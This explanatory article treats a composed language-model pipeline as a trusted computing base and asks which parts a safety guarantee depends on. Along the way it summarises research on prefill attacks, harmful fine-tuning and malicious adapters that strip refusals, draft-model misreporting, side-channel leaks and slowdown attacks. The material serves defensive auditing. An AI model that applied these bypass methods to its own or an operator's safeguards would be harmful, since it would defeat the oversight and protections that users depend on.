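# Which parts of a composed language-model pipeline carry the alignment guarantee

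## Composed pipelines and the idea of a trusted computing base

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. To deploy a chatbot or coding assistant, an operator usually combines this network with smaller models, add-on weight files, formatting code and filters, and the answer a user reads depends on all of them. This chain is called a composed pipeline.

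Developers make safety claims about these services, for example that at most one in a thousand harmful requests in a given set gets a harmful answer. An alignment guarantee is a claim of this kind about a pipeline's behaviour, together with its conditions and evidence. It is usually statistical because it rests on test results. The tests may cover only the large model by itself, in which case they don't show which other parts of the pipeline could make the claim false. For more than four decades, computer security has used the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system on which a security claim depends.

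### One request through the pipeline

When a user types a question into an assistant, a short formatting program called the chat template handles it first. The template adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), marks which words came from the user, and adds an assistant header at the end to mark where the model's answer begins. Operators need the template because the model learned in training to respond to this layout. A tokenizer then cuts the formatted text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number the network can process.

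Those numbers go into the target model, the large model whose behaviour the operator wants to deliver. Its base weights, often many billions of numbers, hold what it learned in training. Many operators specialise it with an adapter, a small file of weight changes that leaves the base weights frozen. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, so the file is small and training takes little compute. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the open sharing of LoRA adapters as commonplace, so a service may well run weight changes that a stranger trained. To save memory and time, operators often also apply quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to the nearest value on a coarser scale.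 This produces a slightly different model, though it usually behaves much like the original.

Each layer of the network passes a list of intermediate values, called activations, to the next. An operator can change the model's behaviour without retraining it by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to these activations. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes an earlier method that adds a refusal-promoting vector only when a prompt's activations match a learned pattern. With this method, the model refuses one category of request and answers the rest normally.

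Running a large model once for every token is slow, and a small draft model speeds it up. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) describes a procedure in which the draft model proposes several tokens in a row and the large model checks them all in a single parallel pass. At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining proposals and samples again from that point. Exact verification preserves the large model's output distribution, while relaxed verification departs from it for more speed. The sampler makes the random choice among possible tokens. Its settings include temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens.

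Some services generate several candidate answers and use a reward model, which scores each one, to pick the best. The last component is a guard classifier, a separate model that screens the output, and often the user's input, and can block either. Operators add one partly because they can update it without retraining the target model.

### What alignment training leaves in the weights

A base model, which is a network that has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it receives, including harmful requests. Developers then train it further on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers. Two common methods for using comparisons are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO). This further training adjusts the model's existing weights rather than adding a separate safety module, and refusing harmful requests is one of the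 resulting behaviors.

Zong and colleagues looked for the weights that carry this habit. They used two pairs of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each pair had an aligned and an unaligned model with the same architecture, and they copied selected weights from the aligned model into the unaligned one. They tested the result on harmful requests that the aligned model had refused and the unaligned one had answered, with up to 30 from each of three benchmarks. In one pair, copying only the MLP weights, which process each token position separately, restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks. Copying only the attention weights, which move information between positions, restored 5, 2 and 10. The researchers also added MLP weights four layers at a time, choosing the most helpful block at each step, and layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six runs.

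*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists findings of still smaller sites, including 50 attention heads that mediate safety behaviour in Llama models and a single neuron where interference is enough to bypass it. The findings differ on the location, perhaps because disabling a part and transplanting it are different experiments, but they all show that a small change inside the network can have a large effect on refusal. They do not establish that safety is a detachable filter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the localization studies cover refusal in particular model families, and that safety is wider than refusal.

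Refusal also depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then had unaligned base models continue from openings of this kind. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a supplied opening, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look almost as safe as an aligned one even if training changes little more than its opening words.

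Alignment training appears to take this shortcut. For each position *k* in a harmful answer *y* to a prompt *x*, Qi and colleagues computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the aligned and the base model's predictions for the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

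Here $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment. They also found that when they forced the answer to begin with harmful tokens, the aligned models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly with the number of forced tokens, from near zero to over 50%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training mostly changes the opening of a refusal. A base model that has begun a refusal will go on refusing, because that is how such texts normally continue. Suppose that beyond some position it gives each next token of the refusal a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Lyu and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, the sensitivity of those later predictions to the weights is below $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$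 for a constant $C$. Training acts through this sensitivity, so it changes the later predictions little. The assumption is an idealisation. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off nearer one half than one, so the theorem describes a tendency. Because the model tends to continue what it has begun, a short harmful passage inside a refusal, even after many safe tokens, could also turn the rest of the answer harmful.

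The pattern persists in models newer than Llama-2 and early Gemma. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports the same dependence on the opening in every recent open-weight family examined, and larger models did little better. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models. Training can reduce it, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows. Summed over the answer, its staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the gain persisted well past the opening.

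Several pipeline components act at the sensitive start of the answer. The chat template writes the tokens immediately before it, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's activations at the assistant header separate harmful from harmless content more clearly than those at the answer's tokens. The sampler can by chance choose a token that doesn't begin a refusal, which is how Qi and colleagues explain why repeated sampling under varied settings sometimes yields harmful answers. Weight changes also affect the opening. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the harmful-answer rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest shifts were in the first tokens.

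The service's interface matters too. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes a feature that let developers write the start of Claude's answer. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to a changelog from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Even a draft model can influence the answer if the operator blends its probabilities into the output. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model with deeper safety training to make a 13-billion-parameter model refuse more reliably. A badly trained small model could make refusals less reliable.

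### The trusted computing base

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

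- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

Anderson drew a consequence from the second condition that applies directly to pipelines. Programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. His example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that limit while most of the operating system ran, including when the operating system acted on a user's behalf. If the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson also did not accept attempted break-ins as a substitute for analysis. Testers can reveal flaws, but if they find none,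 the security of the system is still unknown.

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder generalised the demand for smallness as "economy of mechanism", the principle that a design should be as simple and small as possible. They also explained that security is hard to establish because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, one must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat, which becomes more realistic as the mechanism gets smaller.

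The US Department of Defense (1985) built the idea into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book. The criteria define the trusted computing base as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce the security policy. Designers were to draw its boundary so that nobody needed to trust the elements outside it. The definition adds that correct enforcement also depends on the parameters that administrators enter, such as a user's clearance. In a language-model pipeline, the system prompt and the sampler settings are such parameters.

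*The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) defines the trusted computing base more plainly, as the part of a system that must operate correctly for the whole to be secure. In a pipeline, this means every part whose failure or replacement could break the stated guarantee, which can include parts with no protective purpose, such as a tokenizer. An analyst can find these parts by imagining the worst possible replacement for one component at a time while the others stay the same.

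seL4 itself shows how small a trusted base can be. It is a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system that runs with full hardware privileges, and it has about 10,000 lines of source code where the Linux kernel has about 20 million. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it in separate sandboxes, so an attacker who takes over one of them does not thereby control the rest. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code behaves as its specification requires. The figures in Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* give a sense of the effort: 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 to one. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, and the project accepts no code change without validating them again. Even this proof had a trusted remainder. The 2009 version left out the boot code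 and the assembly code, and it assumed a correct compiler and correct hardware.

### Where the analogy strains

Nobody can read eight billion weights the way a programmer can read 10,000 lines of C, because a single weight has no meaning on its own. There is also no formal specification of a harmful answer for a proof to refer to. Anderson's third condition therefore fails if the target model belongs to the trusted base. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) does count the model weights and the system prompt in the trusted base of systems that act through software tools, although other designers dispute whether the model should be there.

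The Department of Defense's evaluation criteria placed systems in the lower classes when the trusted base covered most of the system, because testing is the best way to evaluate such a system and no test of something so complex is exhaustive. An alignment guarantee has much the same limitation, since its evidence is a rate measured under stated conditions. If any part of the trusted base later changes, that rate may no longer hold.

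Pipelines also lack the isolation that seL4 enforces between programs. An adapter changes the weights the target model computes with, and a steering vector changes its activations, so neither is sandboxed. In five of the six runs by Zong and colleagues, copying in more blocks from the aligned model at some point reduced the number of refusals, even though that model refused all the test prompts. An operator who has checked each part separately therefore still has to test the combination.

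Some parts of a pipeline, however, are ordinary code, and the trusted-computing-base approach works for them as intended. For example, the routine that accepts or rejects draft tokens is short enough for a person to read. If it implements exact verification correctly, even a huge, unreadable draft model cannot change the distribution of the answers, so the operator can leave that model outside the trusted base.

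## Stating the guarantee and sorting the components

To find the trusted base of a pipeline, the operator writes down the guarantee, lists every component, and works out what the worst possible replacement for each one could do. The guarantee comes first because a component can be critical to one guarantee and irrelevant to another.

### Writing the guarantee

A guarantee needs a property, conditions, a threshold and evidence. The property is the behaviour that the operator promises or rules out. The conditions cover who uses the service, what they control and how the operator has set it up. The threshold is the highest failure rate the operator will accept, and the evidence is whatever supports the claim that the real rate is no higher. A complete example might read:

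> Users send single messages from a fixed set of harmful requests and cannot write the start of the answer. Under these conditions, with the listed components and settings, the service gives a harmful answer to at most one request in 1,000. The operator tested the whole service on a random sample from the set, and a named classifier graded the answers. The claim holds at 95% confidence.

Safety engineers in fields such as healthcare and car manufacturing make similar claims in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish the claim and the evidence from the argument, the reasoning that connects them. In a pipeline, much of that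 reasoning has to show that no component has changed since the test in a way that could matter.

The example tolerates a small failure rate because "never" is usually unachievable. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and ask when a filter can block all of them and pass everything else. They prove that if the model can produce every finite string, such a filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given output is forbidden. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for "programs that would perform a harmful action when run". Real services cap the length of an answer, so a perfect filter exists in principle, but for policies like the second, no general method can construct one from the length limit. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend a tolerated error rate, under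 a stated distribution of use and against a stated adversary.

The adversary needs a separate mention because a low average error rate does not limit the damage a determined attacker can do. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of uses are attacks, each attack gets a forbidden answer past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and each such answer causes a loss of at least $\lambda$. The expected loss per use is then at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however rarely the filter errs on ordinary traffic. If 1% of uses are attacks and half of them succeed, one use in 200 ends in a forbidden answer.

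The guarantee's conditions should also include the model's settings, such as temperature. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled one model's answers to a single prompt. They saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Their method needs a judge to label each answer, which can be a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and a different judge could produce a different rate. Their probability is also for one fixed prompt, whereas the example above averages over a set of prompts. A service can meet an average limit of one harmful answer in 1,000 and still answer one particular request harmfully every time.

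Long conversations need a different kind of threshold. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes an agent's reliability with three numbers, $(p, \delta, k)$. One clause of the definition requires that, with probability at least $p$, whenever the agent's compliance score falls below $1-\delta$, it returns to that level within $k$ steps. This allows lapses as long as the agent recovers, so it suits a lapse in tone better than a leaked password. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe the same three numbers differently: $\delta$ sets a confidence level and $k$ is the length of a window. Because the descriptions differ, an operator who publishes such numbers should also publish the definition they rely on.

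A guarantee should also have an expiry date. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) lists in a table the assumptions that rest on a model's or a person's judgement, along with the evidence for each assumption, the inputs it covers and when to retest it. For example, a model that judges whether a document supports a claim is due for retesting every month and whenever the operator replaces the model or the document collection.

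### Whether "guarantee" is the right word

Many security researchers would reserve the word "guarantee" for something stronger. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) call a rule that developers train into a model "inherently conditional and statistical". They point out that a checking mechanism that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Even at a failure rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

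*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects on different grounds. In safety engineering, a safety claim covers all the states that the analysts foresaw and aims to eliminate losses, whereas keeping losses below a tolerable probability is risk management. Some developers of safety methods are just as cautious about their own work. *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers a model's activations by adapting control barrier functions, a mathematical tool for keeping a machine inside a safe region. The paper answers "No" to the question of whether the method gives a worst-case safety guarantee, because its safety data are finite and activations that look safe at one layer can still lead to unsafe text after later layers process them.

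Bensalem and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly use "guarantee" for bounds on a probability rather than for proofs. Their reason is that if each layer of a system comes with such a bound and a list of assumptions, engineers can combine the bounds into one for the whole system. Koomullil uses the term "conditional guarantee" and argues that naming the assumptions lets an auditor inspect them and reject the ones that don't hold. Absolute guarantees are rare. Even seL4's proof had assumptions, and *Unsafe at any AUC* concedes that safety claims hold only relative to the analysts' assumptions and system model.

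The word "guarantee" seems acceptable when the rate and the conditions accompany it, and misleading in a phrase like "guaranteed safe". It fits badly where a single failure would be a catastrophe, because such a guarantee still allows some rate of failure. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. For a fixed prompt and judge, this total is a proven lower bound on the true rate of harmful answers. The upper bound, which a safety claim needs, still comes from sampling and holds only at a chosen confidence level.

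### The example pipeline and its inventory

A customer-service assistant might run on an 8-billion-parameter target model, with a 1-billion-parameter draft model and exact verification to speed up generation. One adapter adds knowledge of the company's products to the target model, and another improves its legal vocabulary. A steering vector biases it towards short paragraphs. For each request, the service generates 16 candidate answers and uses a reward model to pick one. A chat template formats the input, and a guard classifier screens the chosen answer before the user sees it.

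Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a real model of about the target's size, has 32 transformer blocks and 224 weight matrices to which an adapter can attach, according to *Audit Before You Merge* (2026). At 16 bits per weight, its 8 billion weights take up about 16 GB. An adapter's rank sets how thin its own matrices are. At rank 16, a common setting, an adapter that covers all 224 matrices holds about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB. The steering vector has one 16-bit number for each of the 4,096 values that pass between layers, or about 8 KB in total.

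| Component | Format and size | Source | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Weights, 16 GB | Developer's public release | Deployment team |
| Draft model | Weights, 2 GB | Same developer | Deployment team |
| Product adapter | Low-rank weight changes, 84 MB | Operator's own training | Product team |
| Legal adapter | Low-rank weight changes, 84 MB | Stranger's upload to a public site | Product team, and the uploader if the service fetches updates automatically |
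| Formatting vector | 4,096 numbers, 8 KB | Operator's own research | Anyone who can write to the model folder |
| Reward model | Weights | Public site | Deployment team |
| Chat template | Text with program logic, a few KB | Shipped with the target model | Anyone who can write to the model folder |
| Guard classifier | Remote service | Outside vendor | The vendor, possibly without notice |

A full inventory would also list the system prompt, the tokenizer, the sampler settings, the number format of each set of weights and the serving software. Operators can start from an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a system. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) includes pretrained models, datasets, software libraries and configuration files among an AI system's possible dependencies. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Izzo, 2026) presents a tool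 that generates such lists in SPDX 3.0, a standard format with a profile for AI systems. These lists mostly record what a system contains and where it came from, so the operator will usually have to add who can replace each file on the running server.

That last column often contains surprises. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update outside the application owner's control, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration that passed the tests. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives the example of a business assistant whose model comes from a provider, its adapter from the business itself and its tools from elsewhere. To trust the assistant's output, the business must verify which model and adapter the service uses. Employees belong in the column too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list insiders with direct access to prompts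 and configuration as a class of attacker, and note that an insider's mistake can bypass the defences as easily as an attack can.

Version details matter in the format column. *Audit Before You Merge* requires an adapter's declared base model to match the model in use exactly. It applied this check to four adapters intended for version 0.3 of a Mistral model and found that two declared version 0.1 or 0.2.

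### The replacement test

The operator now takes one component at a time and imagines the worst possible file in its place while everything else stays the same. Let $R(c_1,\dots,c_n)$ be the rate of harmful answers from a pipeline with components $c_1$ to $c_n$, and let $F_i$ be the set of all files that position $i$ would accept. The quantity of interest is the highest rate that any of them could cause:

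$$R_i^{*} = \sup_{c' \in F_i} R(c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},\,c',\,c_{i+1},\dots,c_n)$$

The test has three possible results:

- **Outside:** no file in $F_i$ changes the rate. With exact verification, the draft model is outside for this property.
- **Bounded:** the rate can change, but only up to a limit that the analyst can calculate without seeing the file. A reward model that only picks among 16 candidates can raise the rate at most sixteenfold.
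- **Inside:** some file could break the guarantee, and no useful limit applies.

The operator must still compare a bounded result with the threshold. To guarantee at most one harmful answer in 1,000 whatever the reward model does, the operator needs each candidate to be harmful at most once in 16,000.

The analyst applies the test by reasoning, since nobody has the worst possible file. The analyst reads how the pipeline uses the component and works out what the rest of the code would still prevent. The file format matters because it determines $F_i$. If a loader runs code it finds inside a model file, the worst replacement is a hostile program rather than a badly behaved model, and that program could alter every other component on the same machine.

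A component's file size is a poor guide to whether it carries the guarantee. The formatting vector is 8 KB, while the target model's weights are about two million times as large and the 2 GB draft model's about 240,000 times. Yet the draft model cannot affect the distribution of answers, while the vector directly changes the target model's activations as it generates the answer. The template is only a few kilobytes, but it supplies the tokens just before the answer begins, where refusal is most sensitive to changes.

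### Different properties give different results

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list confidentiality, integrity and availability as separate security properties of an AI system. They add alignment, which means that the system doesn't produce disallowed content or actions. A component needs a separate replacement test for each property the operator promises.

For availability, the worst draft model is one whose proposals the target model always rejects. Each checking pass still produces one token, so the service falls back to roughly the target model's ordinary speed, slowed further by the wasted drafting. The slowdown is bounded, but an operator who bought only enough hardware for the faster speed could face an outage. An attacker can also slow the service when the draft model isn't faulty. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) studied an attacker who controls only a document that the service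 reads and adds text that makes the two models disagree. Across seven drafting methods and three tasks, the stronger of its two attacks reduced the speed-up by 12.2% to 36.8%, depending on the task. In the worst case, the target model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. When the service sampled its answers at random, some attacks made drafting slower than not drafting at all.

The draft model can break a guarantee of confidentiality. When its guesses are right, several tokens travel to the user in one network packet, and encryption hides the packet's content but not its size. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag et al., 2024) showed that someone watching the traffic, such as an internet provider, could use the pattern of sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. At temperature 0.3, the attack's accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across the four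 drafting methods tested, against 2% for random guessing. At temperature 1.0, it fell to 24% for one method but stayed above 60% for the others. Padding every packet to the same size reduced the attack's accuracy by 98% but made the data in each packet 230 times as large. These were ordinary drafting methods, so a draft model designed to leak could presumably reveal more.

### A position's power and a file's behaviour

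The replacement test measures the power of a position in the pipeline, not whether the file now in that position behaves well. People often confuse the two. The legal adapter's position would be inside the trusted base even if the current adapter passed every safety test the operator runs, because another adapter could remove the model's refusals. A draft model full of harmful text would still be in a position outside the trusted base for harmful answers.

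If a position in the pipeline has power, the operator has to control who can change the file there and repeat the tests after every change. If the current file behaves well, the operator can use it, but that finding applies only to that exact file.

Swapping in an ordinary alternative is a poor test of whether a component matters to safety. Suppose an operator replaces the legal adapter with another popular one and finds that the refusal rate hardly changes. This doesn't show that adapters are irrelevant to safety, because both adapters were made by people trying to build something useful. The test reveals little about an adapter made by someone who wants refusals to fail, or who damages them by accident. The brief harmful fine-tuning by Qi and colleagues, which removed most of a model's refusals, is better evidence of what weight changes can do. As Amer and colleagues point out for filters,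 an average over ordinary cases does not limit what an adversary can achieve by choosing the case.

Ordinary swaps are still useful in one direction. If replacing one well-meant file with another changes the rate of harmful answers, the position cannot be outside the guarantee.

### Considering components together

Testing one component at a time can also understate the risk. Suppose that in an idealised pipeline the target model refuses every harmful request and the guard classifier blocks every harmful answer. Replacing either one leaves the guarantee intact, so the test would place both outside the trusted base, even though replacing both at once would break the guarantee.

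Components that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, when it requires abilities that are split between them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of programs in which one never requests a dangerous tool and the other always halts when it runs alone, but some pairs are unsafe as a system. Both results use deliberately simple constructions, so they show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The experimental evidence is also limited. *Audit Before You Merge* tested public adapters one by one and found that none improved the base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but it notes that this doesn't prove that no combination could.

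The same caution applies to multiplying small failure rates to claim that two defences are nearly perfect together. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the target model gives harmful answers to 20, and the guard classifier would miss a harmful answer to 50 of them. If the failures are independent, about one request gets through both, which just meets the threshold of one in 1,000. If the guard's 50 misses include all 20 of the target model's failures, 20 get through. Koomullil states the general rule that separate failure rates do not determine the joint rate without a further assumption about how the failures are related. Independence matters much less when every part has to work. If three layers each hold with probability 99%, then by a standard inequality that Bensalem and colleagues use, all three hold with probability at least 97%, however their failures are related.

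Eight components have 28 pairs and 255 combinations, too many to analyse one by one. The inventory's last column helps the operator choose among them, because the most plausible joint failures involve files that the same person or company can change. In the example, the product team controls both adapters, so the operator should imagine the worst pair of adapters as well as the worst single one. Anyone with access to the model folder can change the template and the vector together. The target and draft models come from the same developer, so a compromise there could affect both. The vendor can change only the guard, but the guard's replacement test has to use the other components as they actually run, with both adapters loaded and the vector switched on.

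## Checking a draft model

The draft model in the example pipeline has a billion weights that nobody can inspect. A short routine decides which draft tokens to keep, and that routine determines whether the weights affect the rate of harmful answers. An operator who wants to leave the draft model outside the trusted base should therefore check the routine first.

### Why exact verification works

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently introduced the method now called speculative decoding. Let $p(x)$ be the target model's probability for token $x$ at the current position, after the sampler has applied its temperature and cut-offs. Let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability for the same token. The system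 then takes three steps:

1. It draws a token $x$ from $q$.
2. It accepts $x$ with probability $\min(1,\ p(x)/q(x))$.
3. If it rejects $x$, it draws a replacement from the normalized positive difference between the two distributions:

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(0,\ p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_u \max(0,\ p(u)-q(u))}$$

Step 2 removes some of the tokens that the draft model proposes too often, and step 3 gives the freed probability to those it proposes too rarely.

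To prove that the output follows $p$, add up the two ways in which a token can reach it. The system proposes and accepts $x$ with probability $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, which equals $\min(p(x), q(x))$. It rejects its proposal with total probability $1-\sum_u \min(p(u),q(u))$. Because the target's probabilities sum to 1, this equals $\sum_u \max(0, p(u)-q(u))$, the denominator of $r$. The two cancel, so replacements contribute $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$, and the total is

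$$\min(p(x),q(x)) + \max(0,\ p(x)-q(x)) = p(x).$$

The result does not depend on the draft model's probabilities. *LoopSpec* (2026) states that the property holds for any valid proposal distribution, including the worst one an attacker could devise.

Suppose there are only two possible continuations, one that begins to refuse and one that begins to comply. The target model assigns a much higher probability to refusing, and the draft model does the reverse.

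| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Draft model's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of accepting the token if proposed | 1 | 0.125 |
| Output from accepted proposals | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Output from replacements | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total output | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "comply" four times out of five, but the system accepts only one in eight of those proposals and replaces the rest with "refuse". The service therefore complies 10% of the time, as the target model would alone.

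When the target model checks several proposals in one pass, the system applies this test to each in turn. It discards every proposal after the first rejection because the draft model generated them as a continuation of the rejected token. If every proposal passes, the system draws one extra token from the target model. A pass over $k$ proposals therefore adds between 1 and $k+1$ tokens to the answer.

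*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from a single token to a whole sequence by induction. If the text so far follows the target model's distribution, and the next token has the target model's probabilities given that text, then the longer text follows the target model's distribution too. The rate of harmful answers depends only on the distribution of whole answers, so the draft model cannot change it. With random sampling, a user may still get a different answer when drafting is on, because the system uses its random numbers differently, but each possible answer is exactly as likely as before.

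### A condition hidden in the proof

The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that the proposed token is drawn from the same draft distribution that appears in the acceptance test. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* makes the same assumption when it calculates the chance of a rejection. The draft model may assign any probabilities, but the proposed token must be sampled from the probabilities that the verifier receives.

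The service can comply too often if the drafting process misreports its probabilities. Suppose it always proposes "comply" but reports 0.9 for "refuse" and 0.1 for "comply", the same as the target model. The ratio in the acceptance test is then 1, so the verifier accepts every proposal and the service complies every time. A bug such as a wrong temperature setting could cause a smaller error. Suppose the process samples "refuse" with probability 0.2 and "comply" with probability 0.8, but reports 0.5 for each. The verifier then accepts "comply" with probability 0.2, and the service complies 16% of the time instead of 10%.

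The code that draws the draft token and records its probability belongs in the trusted base, even though the draft model's weights do not. This conclusion is reasoned from the theorem, not from an experiment. The safest arrangement is for trusted code to run the draft model, read its probabilities and draw the token itself. The weights can then supply only numbers, provided that the loader doesn't run code from the draft file.

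If another machine or company does the drafting, the operator cannot check the reported probabilities as easily. One solution, which also follows from the theorem, is to ignore them and treat every proposal as though the draft model had chosen it with certainty. The verifier sets $q(x)=1$ for the proposed token, accepts it with probability $p(x)$, and otherwise draws from the target model's distribution with that token removed. The output then follows the target model's distribution exactly, whatever the drafting process does, as long as that process cannot predict the verifier's random numbers. Generation is slower because this test rejects more proposals. If both models gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the usual test would accept every proposal, and this one would accept 82%.

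Under greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, the sampler always takes the target model's most probable token. The verifier only has to compare the proposed token with that one and replace it if it differs. This check doesn't use the draft model's probabilities, so reporting them incorrectly cannot change the output.

### Testing the implementation

A proof about the algorithm doesn't show that a particular server implements it correctly. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested the implementation in vLLM, a widely used serving program. The core test used three pairs of open Llama and Qwen models, with target models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each pair answered 953 prompts covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge.

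Kadadekar compared the target model's answers with and without a draft model and recorded how many were identical byte for byte. To pass the equivalence screen, a setup must keep its rate of safe or correct answers on each task within three percentage points of the rate without the draft model, as judged by a statistical test of equivalence. Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, must also stay below 0.1 on each task.

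In the most direct test of the replacement idea, Kadadekar trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model on 12,800 pairs of answers with the preference labels flipped, so that it learned to prefer the harmful answer in each pair. By itself, this model refused 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft model. When Kadadekar paired it with the unchanged 3-billion-parameter target model at temperature zero, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the ordinary draft model.

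The outputs matched less often when Kadadekar compared drafting with no drafting. Under the exact rule, 2,592 of 2,859 pairs of answers (90.66%) were identical. Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly affects the sum, and checking several tokens in one pass changes that order. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one ranks first. Refusal rates on the harmful requests were the same with and without drafting in all three model pairs, at 79%, 97% and 98%.

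Of the 267 answers that differed, ten received a different safety label. That is 3.5 label changes per 1,000 comparisons, more than a guarantee of at most one harmful answer per 1,000 would allow. Changes from safe to harmful may well be offset by changes in the opposite direction, but an operator with a threshold this strict should measure the rate of harmful answers with speculative decoding switched on rather than reuse test results from the target model alone.

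The study was also too small to confirm such a threshold. For a single model pair, it could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points. A strict guarantee has to rest mostly on the theorem and on reading the code. A test like Kadadekar's catches gross errors in the implementation.

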